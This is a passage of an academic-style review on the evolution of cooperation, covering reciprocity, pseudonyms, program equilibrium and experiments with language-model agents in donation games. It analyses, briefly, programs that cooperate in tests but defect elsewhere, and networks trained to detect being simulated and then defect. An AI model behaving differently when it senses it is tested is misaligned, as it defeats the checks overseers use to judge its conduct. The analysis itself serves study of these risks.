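Also, choosers can reward only behavior they observe. If a developer selects programs for cooperating in tests, a program that cooperates in tests and defects elsewhere spreads just as well as one that always cooperates.

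### Copies as partners

A program that makes no random choices always produces the same output from the same input. If such an agent meets an exact copy of itself in the same situation, both therefore make the same choice. If programs met only their own copies in the donation game and spread according to their payoffs, cooperation would take over whenever b is greater than c.

Skyrms explains this by comparing two ways of calculating an expected payoff. One, which he names after the statistician Leonard Savage, weights each possible payoff by how common the partner's strategy is in the population. The other, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, weights each payoff by how likely the partner is to have that strategy given one's own. The two methods agree if partners meet at random, but only Jeffrey's gives the right average when partners don't.

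Skyrms uses clones to show how a popular shortcut goes wrong. The shortcut, which Nowak used in one derivation of his kin rule, adds r times the partner's payoff to one's own. In Skyrms's example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when the types meet the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. For clones r is 1, so the adjusted payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
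|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 8 |
| **Defect** | 8 | 4 |

Clones only meet their own strategy, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation takes over. The shortcut wrongly suggests that the two strategies will coexist, because it makes each seem to do better when rare. It is safe in the donation game, where help is worth the same to everyone, but it can mislead in games where the value of help depends on what the recipient does.

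Jeffrey devised his method for individual decisions, and philosophers disagree about whether it recommends the right choices in those cases. Suppose that, in the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, an agent is 90 per cent sure that its partner, a copy, will choose as it does. By Jeffrey's method, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the agent should cooperate. Causal decision theorists object that cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate but doesn't cause it to. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting.

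Defenders of Jeffrey's method can point out that agents who follow the causal argument get nothing when they meet their copies, while agents who reject it get 3. Causal theorists usually answer that cooperators do better because they have better partners, and that each would have got 4 by defecting.

A population can evolve towards cooperation even if this dispute is never settled, because selection depends on the average payoffs of strategies, whatever reasoning lies behind them. Skyrms writes that in evolutionary game theory "the real players are the strategies".

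Both sides agree that if someone interfered with one copy to make it defect, the other would still cooperate. By contrast, a tit-for-tat player whose partner was made to defect would withhold help in the next round. Cooperation between copies therefore depends on their common origin, which makes it closer to help among relatives than to reciprocity.

However, copies of the same program don't always behave the same way. One may bargain for a buyer and another for a seller, or they may have seen different information. Suppose that a program cooperates under one set of instructions and defects under another, and that each copy receives one of the two at random. Then half of a cooperating copy's partners cooperate, and so do half of a defecting copy's, so the copies' choices are uncorrelated even though their code is identical. If a fraction of the pairs instead receive matching instructions,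 that fraction takes the place of r. When b = 4 and c = 1, it must exceed one quarter for cooperators to do better than defectors.

If instructions determine whether a program cooperates, the strategy consists of the program and its instructions together, so two copies with different goals don't carry the same strategy. Random choices inside the program can also make copies act differently. If two copies each cooperate half the time, independently of each other, their actions are no more correlated than those of unrelated programs.

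### How much memory reciprocity needs

Copies can cooperate without remembering anything, but reciprocity requires memory. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, a study of memory for partners, states that players must identify each partner and remember their past interactions. Tit-for-tat requires the least memory because it uses only the partner's last move.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out what a longer record adds. They studied strategies that respond to the partner's last n moves in a donation game that continues indefinitely. They call a strategy a partner strategy if it is never the first to defect and if nobody can do better against it than by always cooperating. With b = 4 and c = 1, a partner strategy may cooperate at most this often:

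| Moves remembered | After one defection among them | After two defections among them |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 75% | – |
| **2** | 87.5% on average | 75% |
| **10, counting defections only** | 97.5% | 95% |

The limits follow from what a defector saves. A player who defects every other round saves 1 over two rounds. Its partner remembers two moves, one of which is always a defection. If the partner withholds help, worth 4, an eighth of the time on average, the defector loses 2 × 1/8 × 4 = 1, which cancels the saving. A partner with a longer memory responds to each defection for more rounds, so it can respond more mildly in each.

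One remembered move is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, and the other player can't gain an advantage by remembering more. In simulations, Glynatsi and colleagues found that cooperation still became more common as memory increased from one to three moves. One reason may be that partner strategies become more common relative to strategies that lead to stable mutual defection, so random mutation is more likely to produce something close to a partner strategy than to a defecting one. The increase in cooperation was much smaller among strategies that only counted defections and ignored when they happened.

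People find even modest demands on memory hard to meet. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had students play a repeated game, either continuously or with a turn of the card-matching game Memory after every round. Without interruptions, most students used complex strategies like win-stay, lose-shift. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, a simpler strategy that sometimes forgives a defection. More students used generous tit-for-tat when the game was interrupted. Those who kept to the more complex strategies earned more in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse at Memory, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same memory capacity.

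People make more errors in remembering who cooperated when they have more partners. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) asked 216 people to recall whether each of several simulated partners had cooperated last time. They were wrong in 9.5 per cent of trials with five partners, 22.5 per cent with ten and 24 per cent with fifteen, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In computer simulations with nine strategies, cooperation didn't survive errors at these rates.

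The memory task was probably harder than everyday life, because the partners chose at random and had no habits to learn. But *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* also reports evidence of forgetting. People in larger groups cooperated more but reciprocated less, and a model in which memories faded within about ten trials explained this slightly better than the alternatives.

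A written record can replace a player's own memory. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put 368 students into groups of eight and paired them anonymously at random for 150 rounds. Before each round, the computer showed both players what they had done in their last few rounds together. Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent without this record, but eventually rose above 50 per cent when the record covered one to four rounds. The students never learned who their partners were, so reciprocity required only that the record reliably match the current partner.

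Cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent, when the record covered two rounds, and significantly lower when it covered four. Ma and colleagues suggest that a longer record makes mutual cooperation more stable but also keeps old defections visible. In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, by contrast, more memory helped cooperation. The difference may come from how people react to old defections, and a program needn't react the same way.

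Players also need memory to learn which strategy works. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* compares learners who consider their expected payoffs against the whole population with learners who consider only their latest interaction. Learners who consider only the latest interaction adopt less generous strategies, which forgive defections less often. So an agent that perfectly remembers its partners' actions may still become unforgiving if its developer updates it on too few results.

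### Cheap new names

A record of past acts is useful only if it stays attached to the player who performed them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when players can change their names for free, as they often can on the internet. In their model, random pairs play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and everyone can see the full history of every name. A fraction t of the players leave after each round, and the same number of newcomers replace them.

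If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous round and otherwise cooperate. Cooperation is then almost complete, with an average payoff close to 1. If players can change names freely, a defector can return as a newcomer with a clean record. For discriminators who trust newcomers, this is as bad as never learning a defector's reputation.

One response is for everyone to defect after any defection by anyone. That would deter a player who never makes mistakes, but a single accident or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population. A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers help established players, who help them in return only some of the time. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must refuse newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. The average payoffs per round are:

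| | Meets a newcomer | Meets an established player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer** | 1 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| **Established player** | 1.58 | 1 | 1.06 |

An established player gains 1 by defecting against another established player. If it then changes its name, it earns 1.11 less in the next round, which it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching. The expected loss is therefore 1, which cancels the gain.

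The dues reduce the average payoff of the whole population to

1 − t/(2 − t),

which is about 0.95 here. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable price of free names, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong. The opening rounds without help in Graser and colleagues' model serve the same purpose, but there both partners lose, whereas dues go partly to established players.

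Copying makes it easy to escape a bad reputation, because an operator can replace a program that has a bad record with an identical one that has none. The problem is more serious when agents are short-lived. If 30 per cent of players leave each round, the average payoff falls to 0.82. By the same calculation, if more than about 38 per cent leave, even refusing every newcomer wouldn't deter defection, because too few defectors would stay long enough to be refused as newcomers again.

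A fee for each new name could replace the dues. Sharing the money among the players would waste nothing in itself, but Friedman and Resnick point out that players who expect to leave soon wouldn't recover what they paid, and that others might stay just to collect payments. If the money goes elsewhere, such as to charity, the fee fails when players differ in wealth. In one example, rich players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. The fee would have to be over 100 to deter a rich player from defecting, but a poor player expects to earn at most about 10 in total and would stay out. Similarly, a fee that excludes individual users might be trivial to a company that runs many agents.

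Their preferred remedy is a certificate that a trusted intermediary issues to each person only once per community. Encryption can keep the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Players can still use other names, but partners defect against anyone without a certificate, so everyone has a reason to keep the certified name. This restores nearly full cooperation without revealing anyone's real identity.

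The scheme assumes that each player has one true identity, which the intermediary can check before issuing a certificate. A program has no such identity. If an operator copies a program and its secret key, every copy can sign as the same agent. If each copy gets its own key, one operator can obtain any number of certificates. Copies running under different names at the same time could also cooperate with one another to build good records. Friedman and Resnick's model doesn't cover this case, because each player in it uses one name at a time.

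The certificate would therefore have to belong to something that is hard to copy, such as the person or company that operates the program. If one copy defected, it would then damage the record of all the others. Reciprocity could still work, but it would give the operator, not the individual copy, a reason to cooperate.

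## Agents that can read one another's code

An operator can hide a program's bad record by renaming the program. Its source code, the instructions it follows, is a different kind of evidence because it determines what the program will do next. Two programs that can read each other's code might therefore cooperate even if they have no past records and will never meet again.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who must each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Both are better off if both allow it than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other allows it. Each programmer submits a program to make the decision, and that program can read the other program's code before it cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither programmer could do better by submitting a different one.

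### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept back to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard. In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, the row program earns:

| | Partner is exact-copy | Partner always helps | Partner always defects |
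|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy** | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Always-help** | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Always-defect** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When two exact-copy programs meet, their texts match, so both cooperate and each earns 3. If one programmer switches to any other program, however clever, the texts differ and the exact-copy program defects. The new program then earns 0 if it defects and less if it cooperates. Neither programmer gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

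Unconditional helpers can't spread among programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves either, because the helpers earn −1 while the others earn 3. But among tit-for-tat players, unconditional helpers earn as much as everyone else, so they can become common by chance.

The exact-copy program is fragile because it defects over even trivial differences in code. If one programmer adds a comment that doesn't change the program's behavior, the two versions defect against each other. With ten equally common versions and random partners, each program would earn 0.3 on average instead of 3. In a population where successful programs spread, the most common version would take over, because a version with a share p earns 3p. But nobody could then introduce an improved version gradually, because the rest would defect against its first few copies.

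### Cooperating if there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

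Two FairBots seem to face a circular problem, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Barasz and colleagues show that they nevertheless cooperate:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second one finds it and cooperates.
2. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first one finds it and cooperates.
3. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof for each. So if such a proof exists, both do cooperate.
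4. The axioms are strong enough to prove the statement in step 3, because it follows from the programs' code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists.
6. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

This argument doesn't require the two programs' code to match, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. A real program can't search forever, but a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length also works if the limit is high enough.

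FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and this detail matters. A program that instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more trusting, but by the same argument two copies of it defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when this program meets a length-limited FairBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so in a proof system that treats the two actions alike, they must choose opposite actions. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

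FairBot also cooperates with unconditional helpers. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful, and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBots, but defect against unconditional helpers. This should make drift towards excessive leniency harder, but doesn't rule it out. FairBots and PrudentBots earn the same when they meet, so FairBots could become common by chance, and unconditional helpers could then do the same.

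### Simulating the opponent

A program could also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, but two programs that did this would simulate each other for ever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet and e is 0.01, each decision goes as follows:

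1. The program draws a random number and, one time in a hundred, cooperates without looking at its opponent.
2. Otherwise it runs its opponent's code. The simulated opponent draws its own random number and may simulate the first program in turn.
3. After 99 simulations on average, a simulated program cooperates outright.
4. Each program in the chain copies the one it simulated, so the original program cooperates too.

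The two programs therefore always cooperate with each other. Against an unconditional defector, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 1 per cent of the time. More generally, a program that cooperates with it with probability x earns

4 × (0.01 + 0.99x) − x = 0.04 + 2.96x,

which is highest when x is 1. No programmer can therefore gain by submitting a different program. For other values, the condition is that (1 − e)b must exceed c, which is Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity with 1 − e in place of w. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy what their opponent did "last".

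*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot and Oesterheld's program also cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates whether or not it runs a simulation, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Programmers who chose different methods could therefore still cooperate, whereas the exact-copy program would defect against both.

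### Assortment among random partners

The assortment coefficient for these programs follows from counting acts of help. The calculations below are derivations from the donation game, not published results. Suppose that partners meet at random in a large population, a share p uses the exact-copy program and the rest always defect. An exact-copy program receives p acts of help on average and gives p, while defectors neither give nor receive any. The coefficient is therefore

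r = p/p = 1,

however rare the program is. A single exact-copy program does no better than the defectors, but as soon as there are two that can meet, they earn more on average whenever b exceeds c. FairBot has the same coefficient against unconditional defectors. An r of 1 is also what clones have if they meet only one another, but here partners meet at random, so help is assorted and partners are not.

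Oesterheld's program receives p acts of help on average and gives p + (1 − p)e, because it sometimes helps defectors. Defectors receive pe and give nothing. Dividing the extra help received by the extra help given yields

r = p(1 − e)/[e + p(1 − e)],

which is the coefficient of a reciprocator with w = 1 − e. The program spreads if

p > ce/[(1 − e)(b − c)].

With b = 4 and c = 1, lowering e makes it easier for the program to spread but requires more computation:

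| e | Share needed to spread | Average simulations per decision with its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 3.7% | 9 |
| **0.01** | 0.34% | 99 |
| **0.001** | 0.033% | 999 |

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a more varied population, with eight programs that included a length-limited FairBot, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Their payoffs correspond to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Partners met at random, and programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In some populations only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional helpers and another cooperative program. When they added two more programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The starting shares were random, so most programs were fairly common from the beginning,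 which makes these simulations weaker evidence than the formulas about whether cooperation can start from a few programs.

### Incentives without a population

Program equilibrium can occur without a population or selection. Suppose two companies deal with each other once and both submit the exact-copy program. Each earns 3, and would earn at most 0 by submitting anything else. The assortment coefficient is undefined because there are no defectors to compare them with. But the reason for cooperating is the same as in a large population.

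The incentive applies to the programmers, since a running program only follows its instructions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes this literature as taking the point of view of the principals who design the policies. This point of view also avoids the dispute over whether to cooperate with one's own copy. A programmer's choice of program affects what the opponent's program does, because the opponent's program reads it, so even causal decision theorists can recommend the exact-copy program to someone whose opponent has submitted it.

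Incentives alone don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Every program earns 0 at best against an unconditional defector, so a programmer whose opponent uses always-defect gains nothing by switching away from it. Cooperative equilibria can also be very unequal. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others were trying to punish it. In the donation game, for example, two programmers could submit the same program, which tells the first player always to help and the second to help 30 per cent of the time. The first would earn 0.2 and the second 3.7, but the first would have no reason to submit a different program because it would then earn nothing.

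In both the population and the one-off deal, cooperation depends on the players being able to read each other's code. It would be unaffected by shuffling partners, but hiding the code would restore the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. We can correctly describe these programs as spreading through assortment of help, but that assortment comes from their conditional responses, as it does for tit-for-tat.

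### Simulating more than one opponent

With three players, each copy of Oesterheld's program would have to simulate two others, so with e = 0.01 every simulation would start an average of 1.98 new ones, and their number could grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by having each program first draw a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. The program then simulates all the players in those rounds, and gives each simulated program a shorter sequence of random numbers, so it has fewer rounds to look back on. The process always ends, and a program that stores its results doesn't have to repeat simulations.

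If all the programs can see the same random numbers, this method supports nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's does. Without shared random numbers, it can fail because players may be unable to coordinate a punishment. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

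Suppose one pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs run separate simulations, so each detects a defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other. They both hire a lawyer in only nine sixteenths of cases, and the defector earns 10.75 on average, more than it would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues show that other punishments don't solve the problem either. The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's action has a fixed effect on everyone's payoff, such as the donation game, so help between several players can still be stable in those games.

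### The price of inspection

Reading a partner's code takes time and computing power. If comparing two texts lowers a program's payoff by h, exact-copy programs earn 3p − h among defectors who earn nothing, so they spread only if p exceeds h/3. With h = 0.3, their share must exceed 10 per cent, even though r is still 1. The same threshold applied to the checkers who gave up some payoff to learn whether their partner was a defector. Free-riding on others' checks undermined those checkers, but it fails here because a program that helps without comparing texts has a different text, so the exact-copy programs refuse to help it.

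Oesterheld's program lacks this protection because it cooperates with unconditional helpers. If each simulation lowers a program's payoff by 0.01 and e is 0.01, two such programs each lose an average of 0.99 to simulations and end up with 2.01. An unconditional helper among them runs no simulations and gets 3, so it can spread. The share that Oesterheld's program needs to spread among defectors also rises, from 0.34 per cent to about 1 per cent. Reducing e to 0.001 would make matters worse, because the simulations would lower the payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

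### When the code shown is not the code that runs

An operator could show its partner the exact-copy program and secretly run always-defect. The partner would cooperate, and the operator would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues count perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the most artificial features of their model. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like, pairs of programs can support only the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

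Imperfect checks may be enough to prevent this. Suppose inspection exposes a false program with probability d, and honest programs help everyone they haven't exposed. A rare cheat then earns 4(1 − d) and honest programs earn 3, so honest programs do better if d is greater than one quarter. This is Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity, with d in place of q. The assortment coefficient also has the same form as in indirect reciprocity, so it approaches zero when honest programs are rare. Even if inspection exposes 90 per cent of cheats, honest programs need an initial share of about 3.7 per cent to spread. The exact-copy program therefore has an r of 1 at every share only if nobody can fake its code.

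### Code that is readable but not predictable

Neural networks raise another problem, even if operators are honest. A large network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and reading them doesn't reveal what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, so FairBot would usually defect against it. An exact-copy program could still compare the weights, but it would also have to compare the instructions each network had received, because identical networks can behave differently if their instructions differ.

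Simulation is more promising because it requires only running the network, although each simulation is a full run of a large model. The network must also be unable to tell that it is being simulated, or its operator could train it to cooperate in simulations and defect in the real encounter. Cooper and colleagues' programs meet this requirement when they simulate one another, but a network might find clues in its input. Duclaux and colleagues point out the same problem with testing a program without seeing its code, because an operator can change how the program behaves on any input the tests leave out.

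Even short programs can be hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs form 36 pairings, and in two of them the outcome depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. In both cases, the statement FairBot must prove is true only because another proof search fails, and proving that failure may take more steps than FairBot's limit allows.

### Partial transparency

Programs may be able to cooperate without exact information about which opponent they face. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, programs receive only a measure of how similar they are to their opponent. Duclaux and colleagues instead gave each program a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reached a threshold they call its caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about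 the opponent's identity that the list removed.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. In one series of simulations, the information reflected how similarly programs behaved, and programs required a probability of at least 80 per cent before cooperating. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. For programs that required only 50 per cent, the transparency needed for cooperation was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information reflected similarities in the programs' text. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when transparency was complete.

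These figures come from one set of eight programs with a fixed level of caution, so they are unlikely to apply to other agents. The sharp threshold also depends on how the two unresolved pairings turn out. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperated fully at high transparency, but there was no longer a single level above which they always did.

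## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Running a large neural network is often the only practical way to find out what it will do. Researchers have therefore begun having large language models (LLMs), the networks behind systems such as Claude and GPT, play the donation game and similar games. A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to an LLM in a written prompt and acts on the reply. These agents produce their own strategies, whereas in most of the simulations so far a modeller supplied the strategies or the rules for generating them. This makes it harder to tell why the agents cooperate.

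### Donations over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents each wrote a one-sentence strategy and then played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, a donor decided how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. The pairings ruled out direct reciprocity. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

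After each game the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This cycle continued for ten generations, and all the agents in a run used the same model. Over five runs per model, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o.

Even Claude's populations succeeded in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold, as it does for discriminators, though five runs are too few to establish one. Cooperation in Claude's populations rose less when donors saw only one round of history, so information about others probably mattered.

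The experiment included both selection and copying, but donations could also have risen because the model tended to make strategies more generous when it rewrote them, even if selection didn't favour generosity. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they couldn't rule out this explanation. In the most successful Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, which is weak evidence that selection was responsible for the rise.

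A control without selection can show how large such a bias is. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one, though its agents solved arithmetic problems instead of playing a cooperation game. All 20 agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a successful agent's. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When the experimenters removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this second increase could be chance, but it is about half as large as the increase under selection, so experiments on cooperation need the same control.

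### Measuring assortment from a log

Vallinder and Hughes didn't calculate an assortment coefficient. A complete log of an experiment is enough to do so:

1. Decide what passes from one agent to the next. This may be the model, the prompt, a written strategy or a program.
2. Code each agent as 1 if it carries the cooperative version and 0 if it doesn't. Use the text of the strategy for this, not the agent's behaviour in the game.
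3. Count how many acts of help each agent gave and received.
4. Subtract the non-carriers' average from the carriers' average, once for help received and once for help given. Divide the first difference by the second.

In the following invented log, six agents play five rounds of the donation game with each of the others. The carriers are prompted to help partners that help them, and the non-carriers are prompted to help as little as possible.

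| Agent | Strategy | Help given | Help received |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| **B** | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| **C** | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| **D** | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **E** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **F** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average of carriers** | | 13 | 11 |
| **Average of non-carriers** | | 2 | 4 |

The coefficient is

r = (11 − 4)/(13 − 2) = 0.64.

If b = 2 and c = 1, rb is 1.27, which exceeds c, so selection favours the carriers. They earn 2 × 11 − 13 = 9 on average, more than the 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 that the others earn.

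Experimenters can also use the log to find where the assortment comes from. Two of each carrier's five partners are carriers, compared with three of each non-carrier's five, so carriers meet carriers slightly less often than non-carriers do. But suppose carriers helped one another at 28 of 30 opportunities and helped non-carriers at only 11 of 45. The extra help carriers give one another then comes from how they respond to their partners, not from who meets whom.

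When strategies differ by degree, as in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, one can replace the 1s and 0s with a quantity such as the share of resources that each strategy prescribes giving in the first round. The coefficient is then the ratio of the two covariances in Queller's rule.

If every agent uses the same model and prompt and writes no strategy of its own, r is undefined because every agent is coded as 1, as when everyone plays tit-for-tat. Some agents may still help more than others, because model outputs are partly random and agents meet different partners. The more helpful agents may even receive more help. But copies of the most and least generous agents would have the same model and prompt, so selection has no heritable difference to act on. If all the agents always help one another, the explanation is how the model responds to the prompt, not assortment.

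An experimenter could create the missing variation by adding a few agents prompted never to help. Vallinder and Hughes's agents did vary, because each wrote its own strategy.

### Four ways to support cooperation

The most direct comparison of mechanisms comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points, didn't name the games and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0". There were four games:

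- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, in which everyone also gets 1 point.
- **Public goods.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are equal, both get that many points. Otherwise the lower number counts, and the player who named it gets 2 points more than that number while the other gets 2 fewer.
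- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Agents played each game once without any support for cooperation, and then with each of four mechanisms. Under repetition, they kept the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent actions. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, agents proposed and voted on a mediator, which played for anyone who delegated to it. Under contracts, they proposed and voted on payments between players that depended on each player's actions.

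The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. Zero means they did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues reported the averages, and the figures for each game are calculated from their published payoffs on the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
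|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 0.72 points on average, while the others earned between 1.06 and 1.28. Each model played equally often against every model, including itself, so GPT-4o gave more help than the others without receiving more.

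Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but much less well in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Retaliation is also harder in public goods games, because a player who withholds a contribution to punish a defector also withholds it from the third player.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected, as discriminators would. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so a good record brought little reward. The fuller record made cooperation rarer, even though it contains the information needed to apply norms such as simple standing.

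The agents' response to the length of the game is also hard to explain by incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents given only their partner's record achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, but 32 per cent when it was 90 per cent. A good reputation is worth more in a longer game, so cooperation should have increased. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

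Mediation and contracts did better, for different reasons. To prove that cooperation can be stable, Tewolde and colleagues use a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating to it has the same effect as submitting the exact-copy program. Delegators help only other delegators, so r is 1 even with random partners. Where mediation failed, it was mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate.

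A contract can instead make cooperation worthwhile whatever the partner does. Suppose that anyone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma collects 1.5 points from the other player. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more against either kind of partner, so cooperation needs no assortment. But agents first had to design a suitable contract, which was hardest in the trust game. There, 83 per cent of Claude's proposals would have made cooperation stable, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

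Tewolde and colleagues then calculated the effect of selection, starting with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those with higher payoffs. Agents achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain under repetition, mediation and contracts, but only 2 per cent without a mechanism. The researchers left out reputation because they couldn't construct a suitable payoff table for it.

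The calculation copies each of the six models exactly, without mutation, so it shows which model would win but not what would happen if new strategies kept appearing. In the simulations by Nowak and by Graser and colleagues, cooperation usually collapsed after lenient mutants had become common, so 99 per cent may overstate how secure cooperation is. Tewolde and colleagues don't report assortment of help, although it could be calculated from their record of more than 50,000 decisions.

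### Models that write strategies and programs

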